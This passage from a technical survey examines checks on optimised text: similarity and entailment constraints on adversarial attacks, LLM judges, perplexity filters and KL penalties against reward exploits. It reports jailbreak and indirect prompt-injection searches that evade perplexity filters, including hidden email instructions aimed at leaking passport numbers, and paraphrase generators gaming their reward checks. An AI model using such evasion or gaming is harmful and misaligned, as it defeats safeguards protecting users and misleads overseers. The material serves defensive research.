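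Chiang and Lee tested this check on the news items that TextFooler had attacked. They replaced one to ten words at the positions where TextFooler had made swaps, using a single type of replacement each time. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity to the original stayed roughly above 0.80. Many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower, so some sentences with random words would pass or come close. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms, and synonyms from the wrong sense about the same as those from the right one. Other forms of the same word scored highest. The scores for the different types overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good swaps from bad.

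A threshold of 0.98 excludes most random words, which helps explain why the stricter search used so few, but it cannot improve the order of the remaining candidates. As the threshold rises, synonyms and antonyms drop out at about the same point, before changes of form do. TextFooler's separate check on word vectors gives some protection against antonyms, because counter-fitting has adjusted the vectors for that purpose.

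Simple arithmetic shows why a single word has so little effect. Suppose an encoder just averages the vectors of 15 words, and that these vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to each other. If k words change, and sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the j-th changed word and its replacement, the similarity of the two sentences is

(15 − k + Σⱼ sⱼ) / 15

Replacing one of the 15 words with an unrelated word (s = 0) leaves a similarity of 14/15, or 0.93. Replacing three leaves 0.80. Replacing one word with an antonym (s = 0.7) leaves 0.98, and with a synonym (s = 0.8), 0.99. The 14 unchanged words contribute almost the whole score, so a synonym and an antonym score almost the same. Real encoders account for word order and context, so their scores will differ, but they have the same difficulty registering one decisive word among many unchanged ones.

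As in ordinary word embeddings, antonyms score high because they occur in similar contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the same explanation for why a sentence and its negation, such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", have highly similar vectors. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), studies have found that the antonym problem persists in modern transformer encoders, even after large-scale training to match related texts.

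Training on more suitable examples helps a little. Chiang and Lee repeated their test with two encoders trained on people's ratings of sentence similarity, which separated antonyms from synonyms better. At least one still could not distinguish the right sense of a word from the wrong one. Two strong general-purpose encoders, one trained on a billion pairs of texts, did no better than Google's. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a negated version, and most of the encoders did not score the paraphrase clearly higher.

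Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) built over 13,000 harder tests of this kind in *Sentence Smith*. Each has a sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a *foil* that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" has the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and the foil "The tiger bites the snake", which uses exactly the same words as the original. An encoder that responds mainly to shared words will rate the foil as closer to the original than the paraphrase. A word-swapping search produces text much like these foils, since it leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

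The choice of reference sentence can weaken the check further. BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from BERT, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.936 but compares each new sentence with the one before the latest swap. That threshold allows the vector to turn by about 20.6 degrees at each step. Four steps in the same direction could each pass the check yet turn the vector by about 82 degrees in total, leaving a similarity of only 0.13 to the original. Comparing each version with the original text prevents this.

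### Entailment as a stricter test

Similarity is the wrong relation for checking that meaning survives. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for the value of p in 24 = 2p and in 24 = 3p, which are very similar questions with different answers. A better criterion is that each text *entails* the other, meaning that anyone who accepts either one must accept the other.

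The direction of entailment matters. "Mill Lane bridge closes to everyone" entails "Mill Lane bridge closes to vehicles", but not the reverse. A rule that tested only whether the altered text entails the original would therefore let a search replace "vehicles" with "everyone". Testing in both directions rejects that swap. Like a synonym rule, it also rejects replacing "everyone" with "vehicles", even when this would correct a false summary. To correct errors, the program would have to compare the summary with the notice and require only that the notice entail the summary. A very short summary easily meets that requirement because it makes few claims that could be false.

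Smaller models trained on pairs of sentences can estimate whether one entails or contradicts the other. Li and colleagues used such a model to filter their foils, keeping only those it classed as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two annotators checked 200 of these and found a change of meaning in 98% to 100%, depending on the annotator and the dataset. The model is evidently reliable when it assigns high confidence to a contradiction, though the edits were designed to change the meaning. The check does not measure how many changes of meaning the model misses, and a search could exploit those.

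Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, give some idea of the size of that gap. They trained a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning to produce sentences that a sentiment classifier would mislabel. A paraphrase earned a reward only if it passed three automatic checks:

- An entailment model had to put the probability of a contradiction with the original below 0.2.
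- The cosine similarity of the sentence vectors had to be at least 0.8.
- A language model had to put the probability that the sentence was acceptable English at 0.5 or more.

The generator soon learned to pass the checks by cutting a review down to a fragment such as "safe conduct.", the title of the film, and by adding "although" and "nonetheless" to sentences. Roth and colleagues added rules against both, including a 30-character limit on the difference in length.

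With all five rules in place, the best version found at least one successful paraphrase for 88.1% of a set of financial sentences. In a small human check, only 59% of its sampled successes kept the original sentiment, compared with 50% for the strongest rival attack under the same constraints. Without the extra training, all of the paraphrasing model's sampled successes kept the original sentiment, but successes were about eight times rarer. The constraints were the same in each case, so the difference must come from the optimisation. Rules that seemed adequate for ordinary paraphrases let through many errors once the text was optimised to fool the classifier.

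In one of the published successes, this happened without any factual error. In the original, net sales "decreased to" EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million, and in the paraphrase they "were limited to" that amount. An entailment model is unlikely to flag the change, because the figures are the same and the sentences do not contradict each other. But the new wording is less negative, and a reader might reasonably call it neutral.

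### Language models as judges of meaning

Large language models can apply more detailed criteria than an entailment model. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Mini as a hard constraint in a search for rephrased exam questions that would make another model answer wrongly.

1. A cheaper language model proposes several rephrasings of the current question.
2. The program keeps those that make a chosen wrong answer more likely than the best question so far.
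3. The judge compares each of these with the original question. It must find that the two entail each other, that the new version adds and omits nothing essential, and that the meaning and the correct answer are unchanged.
4. The program carries the strongest accepted questions into the next round.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of questions with at least one successful attack in 30 trials rose from 10.2% with the original wording to 36.9%. Liang and colleagues report an error rate of 0.00 for preservation of meaning. But the same judge had already filtered out the questions it would have counted as errors, just as the stricter TextFooler had filtered out grammatical errors before they were counted.

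The comparison of the judge with two human annotators is more informative. The judge accepted every pair that the annotators considered equivalent, but also many that they did not. Its precision was 0.774 against one annotator and 0.677 against the other, which means they rejected 23% and 32% of the pairs it accepted. These estimates are rough, since the published percentages could have come from a sample as small as 52 pairs.

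If the same share of the successful attacks were invalid, the 36.9% would fall to between 25% and 29%, still far above 10.2%. The true invalid share could be larger because of step 2. If a rephrasing has changed the question's meaning, the supposedly wrong answer may now be right, and the attacked model will be more likely to give it. If a quarter of the accepted questions had changed in meaning, and these were three times as likely as the others to produce the wrong answer, half of the successful attacks would use a changed question. About 18% of the questions would still have a valid attack, so the finding that rephrasing can mislead the model would probably hold, though with a much smaller effect.

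Validating a judge on a fixed set of examples may not reveal this problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmful content can agree well with people on such sets yet perform near chance on text produced by attacks. Judging harm is a different task from judging meaning, but the same kind of shift in inputs occurs whenever a search selects the text to be judged.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, looked for rephrased questions that would cause a model to misreport a document it had been given. They used a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, to judge whether the original and rephrased questions entailed each other. To check this judge on the output of attacks, they had two annotators assess 150 examples from across the attacks, models and datasets. The judge's agreement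 with them gave Cohen's kappas of 0.680 and 0.639. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it does not translate directly into an error rate. If the judge and an annotator each accepted 80% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that they disagreed on about one pair in nine.

Calling a language model for every candidate would have taken too much computation in the attacks that try thousands of word swaps. For these attacks, Sharma and colleagues took candidates from BERT, filtered them during the search by the cosine similarity of sentence vectors, and applied the judge only to the final result. This also makes the judge a more independent check, because the search never optimises against it. The drawback is that the whole search may be wasted on text that the judge then rejects.

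In two of their other attacks, a language model wrote complete rephrasings and a judge checked the meaning during the search. On one set of general-knowledge questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the attacked model, these attacks succeeded on 14% and 20% of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly, while the two word-swapping attacks succeeded on 2% and 0%. The word-swapping attacks also produced much stranger English, with average perplexities of 549 and 773, compared with 89 and 103 for the rephrasings. Neither the cosine filter nor the entailment test measures whether a sentence reads naturally, so a search that has to meet only those two conditions can still return very unlikely text.

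## Setting limits on the likelihood of the whole text

A perplexity limit directly excludes strange English by rejecting any text that is too unlikely under the reference model. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, a limit of 250 would fall well between the averages for the word-swapping attacks and those for the rephrasings. The check takes little compute, because the reference model processes each text only once, and it needs no hand-written grammar rules. The difficulties are choosing the limit and relying on a single number to judge a text.

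### Choosing the threshold

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) studies documents that someone has rewritten so that AI search engines will favour them. One of the defences it tests is a perplexity limit, and its settings illustrate the usual procedure:

1. Choose a reference model. The study used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.
2. Score natural texts of the kind that the limit should accept. The study scored 120 documents that nobody had manipulated.
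3. Take a high percentile of these scores as the threshold. The 99th percentile was 45.63.
4. Count the false alarms, meaning natural texts that exceed the threshold, among texts that played no part in setting it.

The threshold is valid only for the model used to set it. Different models split text into different tokens and are trained on different data, so a perplexity of 45 under one may correspond to 20 or 80 under another. The threshold depends just as much on the natural texts used to set it, and one based on news reports will reject much poetry and computer code.

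A percentile is a safer basis for the threshold than an average, because a few natural texts have very high perplexities. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), 495 ordinary passages from a question-answering dataset had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1. A limit two standard deviations above the mean would be 231, far higher than the perplexity of most of the passages. Even a percentile can be unreliable in a small sample. With 120 documents, the 99th percentile depends on the two or three highest scores, so one unusual document can shift it a lot.

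Estimating a low false-alarm rate also takes many texts. In *TANGO* (2026), a paper on detecting watermarks in machine-written text, none of 500 natural texts crossed the detector's threshold, but the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate still extended to 0.74%. A system that screens a million texts a day could therefore wrongly reject up to 7,400 of them. For 120 texts without a false alarm, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 3.0%.

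How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. Wrongly rejecting a text means drawing another sample in best-of-n, but refusing a customer in a chat service. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generated training text in Indian languages, could be strict because it could always generate more. It set a separate limit for each language at the 80th percentile of clean samples, so that about one clean text in five would fail. Its developers then inspected the results and raised the limit for languages in which too much good text was failing.

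### Whole texts and windows

A short stretch of gibberish can disappear in the average. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which 180 are ordinary, with a mean surprisal of 3 nats, and 20 in a row are very odd, with a mean of 8 nats. The mean for the whole text is

(180 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 200 = 3.5 nats

The text has a perplexity of 33, compared with 20 for a text made entirely of ordinary tokens. Many natural texts also have a perplexity of 33, so no sensible limit would reliably reject this one.

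A *windowed* score averages over short stretches instead and keeps the highest result. If the program divides the text into windows of 10 tokens, at least one window falls entirely within the odd stretch, and that window's perplexity is about 2,980. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which tries to protect product rankings from manipulated descriptions, uses windows of this length for this reason. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found scoring entire texts ineffective. Its method splits each text into two chunks and checks both the higher perplexity and the difference between the two.

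Windows need a higher limit than whole texts because names, figures and technical terms can make short stretches of ordinary writing surprising. We can estimate how much higher with an idealised calculation, assuming that surprisal in natural text has a mean and standard deviation of 3 nats, that tokens vary independently, and that the averages follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the average is 0.21 nats over 200 tokens but 0.95 nats over 10 tokens, and a 200-token text has 20 windows, any of which may have an unusually high average. The table gives the resulting scores, with perplexities in brackets.

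| | Whole text | Highest of 20 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, average | 3.0 nats (20) | 4.8 nats (118) |
| Limit that 1% of ordinary texts exceed | 3.5 nats (33) | 6.1 nats (455) |
| Text with 20 odd tokens | 3.5 nats (33) | 8.0 nats (2,980) |

The limit for whole texts almost equals the score of the text with the odd stretch, so it would catch only about half of such texts. The limit for windows would catch nearly all of them with the same rate of false alarms. Real documents differ from one another more than this calculation assumes, and surprisal is less evenly distributed within them, so both limits would have to be higher in practice.

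A windowed limit also depends on the length of the text. A 2,000-token document has 200 windows instead of 20, so under the same assumptions the limit of 455 would wrongly reject almost 10% of such documents instead of 1%. The developer therefore has to calibrate the limit using texts as long as those it will screen, or raise it for longer texts.

### Why the most probable text is not natural

The texts to which a model gives the highest probability are often useless, but they would count as the best under an upper limit on perplexity, where lower is always better.

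The most likely outcome can be untypical. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, with a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. That is 161 times the probability of any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails. But there are 38,760 sequences with 14 heads, and together they have a probability of 19%. Adding the sequences with 13 or 15 heads brings the total to over 53%, so 20 flips will probably give 13 to 15 heads and will hardly ever give 20.

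Surprisal gives the same result in a form that also works for text. In bits, which use logarithms to base 2, heads has a surprisal of 0.51 and tails 1.74. The all-heads sequence therefore averages 0.51 bits per flip. A sequence with 70% heads averages

0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits

This is the coin's *entropy*, the expected surprisal per flip. In 100 flips, the number of heads falls between 60 and 80 about 98% of the time, so the average surprisal is between 0.76 and 1.00 bits per flip. Fewer than 3% of all possible sequences have that many heads, but together they have nearly all the probability. With more flips, this range narrows around 0.88 bits.

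Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, give the general definition. For a source with entropy H per token and a small tolerance ε, the typical set contains every sequence of T tokens for which

| (1/T) Σₜ surprisal(xₜ) − H | < ε

As T grows, the probability that a sample falls in this set approaches 1. The most likely sequence usually lies outside the set. For example, the run of heads lies outside it for any tolerance below 0.37 bits.

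This definition assumes that the source keeps the same statistics throughout, which is untrue of a language model. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) removes that assumption by replacing H with the average of the model's entropy at each position, given the words before it. The paper proves that the mean surprisal of long text sampled from the model approaches this average. For example, if the surprisal at each position has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the mean over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, and at most 4% of samples can differ from the average by more than 0.5 nats.

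*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) used an exact search to find the most probable text a model could write, whereas earlier work had mostly used approximate methods. For a Chinese-to-English translation model, the most probable translation was the empty string for 57.7% of source sentences. LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, gave its highest probability to an empty answer for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. Two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions did so for 16% and 7.7%. Some of the most probable answers were copies of the instruction.

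This can happen even if the model has learned its data perfectly. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. Each has a tiny probability because the total is spread over so many. Suppose that a small share of the training examples instead have one of 10 bad outputs, such as an empty string. A good abstract remains the most probable output only if that share is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model will rank a bad output first, although sampling from the model would produce one only about once in a trillion attempts.

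An upper limit on perplexity catches some of these failures but not others, because perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token, not the total. Suppose the model gives an empty translation a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its total surprisal is 9.2 nats, far less than the 60 nats of a good 60-token translation that averages 1 nat per token. But the empty translation has only one token, the one that ends the text, so its average is also 9.2 nats and the limit would reject it. Now suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in a billion to an untranslated 60-token copy of the source sentence. The copy's total surprisal is 20.7 nats, or 0.35 nats per token, for a perplexity of 1.4. Both its total and its average are lower than the good translation's, so the limit would accept it.

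Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, and found that it was nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed a complete sentence. They attribute the problem to a few degenerate outputs that rank above many good ones, rather than to high probability itself, and think that removing those outputs solves it. This supports excluding specific failures, such as copying, and implies that a rule against all highly probable text will also reject some good text.

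### Adding a lower limit

The average most often falls too low because the text repeats itself. Language models tend to give a repeated phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Suppose a program writes "Mill Lane bridge closes to vehicles on 3 March" ten times. If the first occurrence averages 3 nats per token, the second 1 nat and the other eight 0.2 nats each, the mean is 0.56 nats and the perplexity is 1.8. This is well within an upper limit, so the text would be accepted as natural English. Ahmed and Singh plotted the model's entropy during generation and found that it too fell below the usual range for repetitive text and rose above it for gibberish.

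In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) had people rate stories and news summaries, some written by humans and others produced by a range of generation methods. The surprisal of the human texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy. Texts whose total surprisal was within one standard deviation of that entropy received significantly higher ratings than the rest. The worst-rated texts were mostly too predictable, with much lower surprisal, partly because several of the methods were designed to find probable text. A search against a reward model might produce more texts whose surprisal is too high.

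These findings support both a lower and an upper limit on likelihood. A developer can set both from the same natural-text scores, for instance at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which gives a total false-alarm rate of about 2%. Suppose 98% of the council's past notices have a perplexity between 9 and 45, or 2.2 to 3.8 nats. The table applies this range to the Mill Lane summaries, the gibberish with a predictable ending, and the repeated sentence.

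| Text | Mean surprisal | Perplexity | Upper limit of 100 | Range from 9 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 2.9 nats | 18 | Accepted | Accepted |
| False summary | 2.7 nats | 15 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Gibberish | 8.0 nats | 2,980 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Gibberish with a predictable ending | 4.5 nats | 90 | Accepted | Rejected |
| One sentence ten times | 0.6 nats | 1.8 | Accepted | Rejected |

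The narrower range rejects two more bad texts, one at each end, and still accepts the false summary.

It is safer to centre the range on the measured likelihood of natural text than on the model's entropy. Ahmed and Singh draw on an earlier proof that a model can predict natural text almost as well as possible but, in the worst case, still have a very different entropy when it generates long texts. A range centred on the model's entropy could then exclude much of what people write. Mudireddy and colleagues make the related point that a model's typical set is a vanishingly small part of all the grammatical texts of a given length. Human texts fell near the model's entropy for the models and tasks that Meister, Wiher and colleagues studied, and a developer can easily check whether the same is true of their own model by scoring human texts with it.

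The main drawback of a lower limit is that good but highly predictable text, such as legal notices, recipes and well-known quotations, may fall below it. In one dataset in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, a lower limit intended to catch planted documents would mainly have penalised the most reliable genuine passages.

One possible remedy, used by Mudireddy and colleagues, is to compare a text's surprisal with the model's entropy at the same positions. A familiar quotation passes because both are low and the difference is close to zero. Unfortunately, repeated text also passes. By the tenth copy of the sentence about Mill Lane bridge, each next word is almost fully predictable, so surprisal and entropy are both near zero. A fixed lower limit on surprisal catches the repeated sentence but may also reject the quotation, while the comparison with entropy accepts both. A separate test for repeated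 phrases would distinguish the two texts better than either method.

### Different texts with the same average

Even a text in the middle of the range may be bad, because the range constrains only one average. With the coin, 70 heads followed by 30 tails has the same probability as a well-mixed sequence with 70 heads. It belongs to the typical set for any tolerance, although no one would believe it came from ordinary flips. A language model accounts for order, since it predicts each token from the ones before it, but the average discards where the surprises occurred. A text that alternates between clichés and nonsense can have the same average as a plain news report.

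Meister, Pimentel and colleagues argue that people spread information more evenly than this, and that a natural sentence does not make up for a very improbable first half with a very predictable second half. They therefore define a *locally typical* text as one in which every token has a surprisal close to the entropy at its position:

| surprisal(xₜ) − Hₜ | < ε for every t

The differences did cluster around zero when human writing was measured against trained models, but the definition is awkward as a pass-or-fail rule for a whole text. For the biased coin, heads falls 0.37 bits below the entropy and tails 0.86 bits above it. A tolerance of 0.5 bits therefore accepts only the all-heads sequence, while a tolerance of 0.9 bits accepts every sequence. Natural writing needs an occasional surprising word, just as a representative record of the coin needs some tails.

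They used the idea to generate text, not to filter it. At each step, their method keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy, adding tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen level, and samples from them. Their human evaluation suggests that typicality is a weak indicator of quality once text is reasonably fluent. In the main comparison, every method of generating stories with a fine-tuned GPT-2 received an average rating between 4.09 and 4.15, and stories written by people received 4.12. Their method scored 4.15 at one setting and 4.13 at another, with standard errors of 0.02.

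Typicality also has nothing to do with truth. Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that high probability means "typical, not correct", because a language model's training objective doesn't refer to the world. A common misconception may well be more typical than its correction.

### Results under attack

Most tests of perplexity filters come from computer security, where attackers search for input that makes a language model misbehave. The proxy is the chance that the attack succeeds, and the filter is a hard constraint on the input.

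*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) was an early evaluation of perplexity limits on strings optimised by a search to make chatbots answer harmful requests. The strings were unreadable because nothing in the search favoured natural language. Jain and colleagues set the limit at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests without such strings, and set a second limit in the same way for windows of 10 tokens. Across five models, the whole-text filter caught at least 99% of the attacks and the windowed filter caught all of them.

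The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On ordinary instructions from a standard test set, the whole-text filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, which Jain and colleagues describe as about one in ten. They considered that rate untenable for a filter used alone and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of refusing them. The choice of calibration texts probably explains part of the problem. The limit was set to accept every request in the calibration collection, but everyday instructions are a different kind of text. The rate also depended on the reference model. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the ordinary prompts with one model and 16.2% with another.

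Jain and colleagues also made the search take perplexity into account. It could then get past the whole-text filter almost every time, but only about 20% of its strings passed the windowed filter, and by that point they were roughly as ineffective as no attack. This result was encouraging, but it depended on the search method, and Jain and colleagues left open whether a stronger optimiser would do better.

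A year later, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan tested a similar filter on a harmless task in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024). They trained three language models never to write the word "purple", then searched for prompts that would make them write it. A program can check exactly whether the word appears, so a vague definition of harm can't explain a failure. Without a filter, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time when a prompt included an optimised string. The perplexity filter at first separated these prompts perfectly from natural ones and raised the figure to 100%.

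Once the search took the filter into account, the models avoided the word in 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of cases. The attacking prompts now had much lower perplexity than natural prompts, and almost all of them scored lower than any natural prompt in the comparison. An upper limit on perplexity low enough to reject those prompts would also have rejected every natural prompt.

Kim and colleagues conclude that no filter based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack. That is a little too strong, since a minimum score would have caught prompts that scored so far below the natural range. But the search had no reason to avoid low scores, and since it could move the average so far, it could probably have kept it within the range. Kim and colleagues also scored only whole prompts, so the experiment does not show how well a windowed filter would have worked.

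*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests on a more realistic problem. An attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar entry that an assistant retrieves, aiming to make the assistant reveal private information such as a passport number. The study compared attacks from different search methods, including one that adds strings of unrelated tokens and two others that produce readable sentences.

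The filter detected 68% to 90% of the unreadable strings, depending on the model under attack, with limits that flagged between 0% and 1% of ordinary emails. A windowed score worked best with windows of 20 tokens, twice the length that worked best for Jain and colleagues. It detected 81% of the strings without flagging any ordinary email. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every subject.

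The filter performed poorly against the readable attacks because they had no noticeable peaks in perplexity. Even with the limit set to flag 1% of harmless text, which Shi and colleagues already considered a high rate, the best attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded more than 90% of the time. The search that found this attack produced natural language even though it did not take the filter into account. These tests covered the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

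The study of rewritten web documents found the same weakness in 2026. Only 15 of 616 manipulated documents (2.4%) exceeded the perplexity limit of 45.63, which was set at the 99th percentile and so should flag about 1% of natural documents. The filter moved flagged documents below the others in the ranking rather than removing them, and the results were close to those with no defence. A stricter limit would have demoted more genuine documents without reliably finding the manipulated ones, whose perplexity was mostly unremarkable.

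## Penalising divergence from a reference model

A KL penalty acts on the model that writes the texts, rather than on each finished text as a perplexity limit does. The reference model is normally a copy of that model from before this stage of training. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how strong the penalty must be to limit a given exploit.

### The objective and its optimum

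Training tries to maximise the mean reward r(x) minus β times the divergence of the model π from the reference model π₀:

J(π) = Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β D(π‖π₀)

No program can add up every possible text, so in practice it works from samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The reward model's score arrives at the end of the text, and each token along the way incurs a charge of

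β [ln π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − ln π₀(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the penalty for choosing that token is 1.1β. Choosing a token that has become less likely increases the reward, although the average penalty over the model's own output cannot be negative. Penalties are summed over the text, so at an average of 0.05 nats per token, 200 tokens come to 10 nats, which with β = 0.1 subtracts one point of reward.

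The optimum stated earlier follows from this objective. Written in full, it is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β ln[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z

When we put this expression for r(x) into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum when π equals π*.

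Comparing two texts removes Z. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators trained in the same way, gives the ratio as

π*(x₁)/π*(x₂) = [π₀(x₁)/π₀(x₂)] · exp([r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β)

If two texts are equally likely under the reference model, the first factor is 1 and the proxy alone determines which becomes more common. A larger β weakens the proxy's effect but never reverses it. In the Mill Lane example, the accurate summary stays more common than the false one only if β exceeds 2.2. At that weight, an extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds by just 1.6.

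### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the *prior*, the probabilities before any evidence. The factor exp(r(x)/β) is the reward's evidence about each text, and π* is the *posterior*, the prior updated by that evidence.

The match is exact in one of Korbak and colleagues' cases, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose two texts are equally likely at first, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimal model writes them 75% and 25% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for the two texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

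A smaller β amounts to counting the same evidence more than once. At β = 0.5 the exponent doubles, so 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, and the shares become 90% and 10%. Those shares would be right if two independent classifiers had returned the same results, but there was only one, so any mistake it made also counts twice. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a general expression for the true reward lost by training on a faulty proxy, and concludes that the proxy's influence grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

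The Bayesian reading also explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, moving probability from any text to a higher-scoring one raises the mean reward, so the optimal model writes only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write one film review that scores 5.0 and each of a thousand others that score 4.9. A model trained only to maximise reward would write the first review every time. With a penalty at β = 0.5, the first review becomes only 22% more likely than each of the others. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability.

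Korbak and colleagues infer that the method works because of the divergence term, and that reward maximisation contributes little. They concede that their account does little to help choose β. It does separate two ways in which training can go wrong: the target π* may be bad, or the trained model may fail to reach it. Errors in the proxy are part of the target, so a better training algorithm only reproduces them more accurately.

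### The weight at which an exploit takes over

How strong the penalty has to be depends on how rare the exploit is and how much extra reward it earns. Suppose that ordinary text has a reward of 1. An exploit has a reward of 5, and the reference model would write it once in a million texts. The odds of the exploit against ordinary text under π* are then very nearly

10⁻⁶ × exp(4/β)

At β = 0.5 the exponential is e⁸, or 2,981, and the exploit has a probability of about 0.3%. At β = 0.25 it is e¹⁶, or 8.9 million, and the probability is about 90%. The odds are even when exp(4/β) equals a million, which gives

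β = 4 / ln(1,000,000) = 4 / 13.8 = 0.29

| β | Share of exploits | Mean reward | Divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.01 | 0.02 nats |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 1.09 | 0.2 nats |
| 0.3 | 38% | 2.5 | 4.6 nats |
| 0.25 | 90% | 4.6 | 12.1 nats |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 5.0 | 13.8 nats |

The change is abrupt because the weight β acts through an exponential. Writing only the exploit adds 13.8 nats of divergence and 4 points of reward, so it raises the penalised reward once the penalty falls below 0.29 points per nat. A developer who lowered β from 0.5 to 0.4 would see almost no difference, but two more cuts of similar size would turn nearly all of the output into exploits.

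An exploit's rarity gives limited protection, because only the logarithm of its probability under the reference model enters the formula. An exploit that the reference model writes once in a billion texts takes over at β = 0.19, and one that it writes once in a thousand takes over at 0.58. If the exploit's advantage doubles from 4 points to 8, its reference probability has to fall from one in a million to one in a trillion to keep the switch at 0.29. The relevant probability is the total for all texts that use the same trick, so a million different strings, each with a probability of one in a trillion, together count as one in a million.

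A high enough β would stop the exploit, but it would also limit real improvements. Suppose that 1% of the time the reference model also writes an excellent text with a reward of 2. At β = 0.5, its share rises only to about 7%. Lowering β to 0.25 would raise the share to 36% if there were no exploit, but with the exploit it is only 5%. No value of β in this example raises the excellent text's share much above 15%, and at that point exploits already make up a large part of the output.

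The example also shows that the guarantee against collapse is limited. At β = 0.25, ordinary text still has a positive probability, but if the exploit is a single string, the model writes that string nine times out of ten.

Training can do worse than the formula because the network may be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for pass-or-fail rewards. For example, suppose the network can represent one model that passes 95% of the time at a divergence of 2 nats, with varied output, and another that passes 99% of the time at 6 nats by repeating a few safe answers. The penalised objective is higher for the repetitive model whenever β is below 0.01, even if a model the network can't represent would be both varied and always correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that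 maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

The direction of the divergence adds to the problem. D(π‖π₀) averages over what the trained model writes, so it is high when the model writes things the reference model would not, but it is much less sensitive to what the model has stopped writing. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during training. Raising β sharply reduced D(π‖π₀), but D(π₀‖π), which measures how well the trained model still covers the reference model's output, fell much more slowly. A model can therefore have a low D(π‖π₀) and still have lost many of its former ways of answering.

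### Best-of-n sampling and token masks

Best-of-n has no penalty term, but the number of draws limits its divergence. Rank all the texts that the reference model can write by proxy score, and let u be a text's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n draws multiplies the probability of a text at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The mean logarithm of this factor, over the texts that best-of-n keeps, is

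ln n − (n − 1)/n

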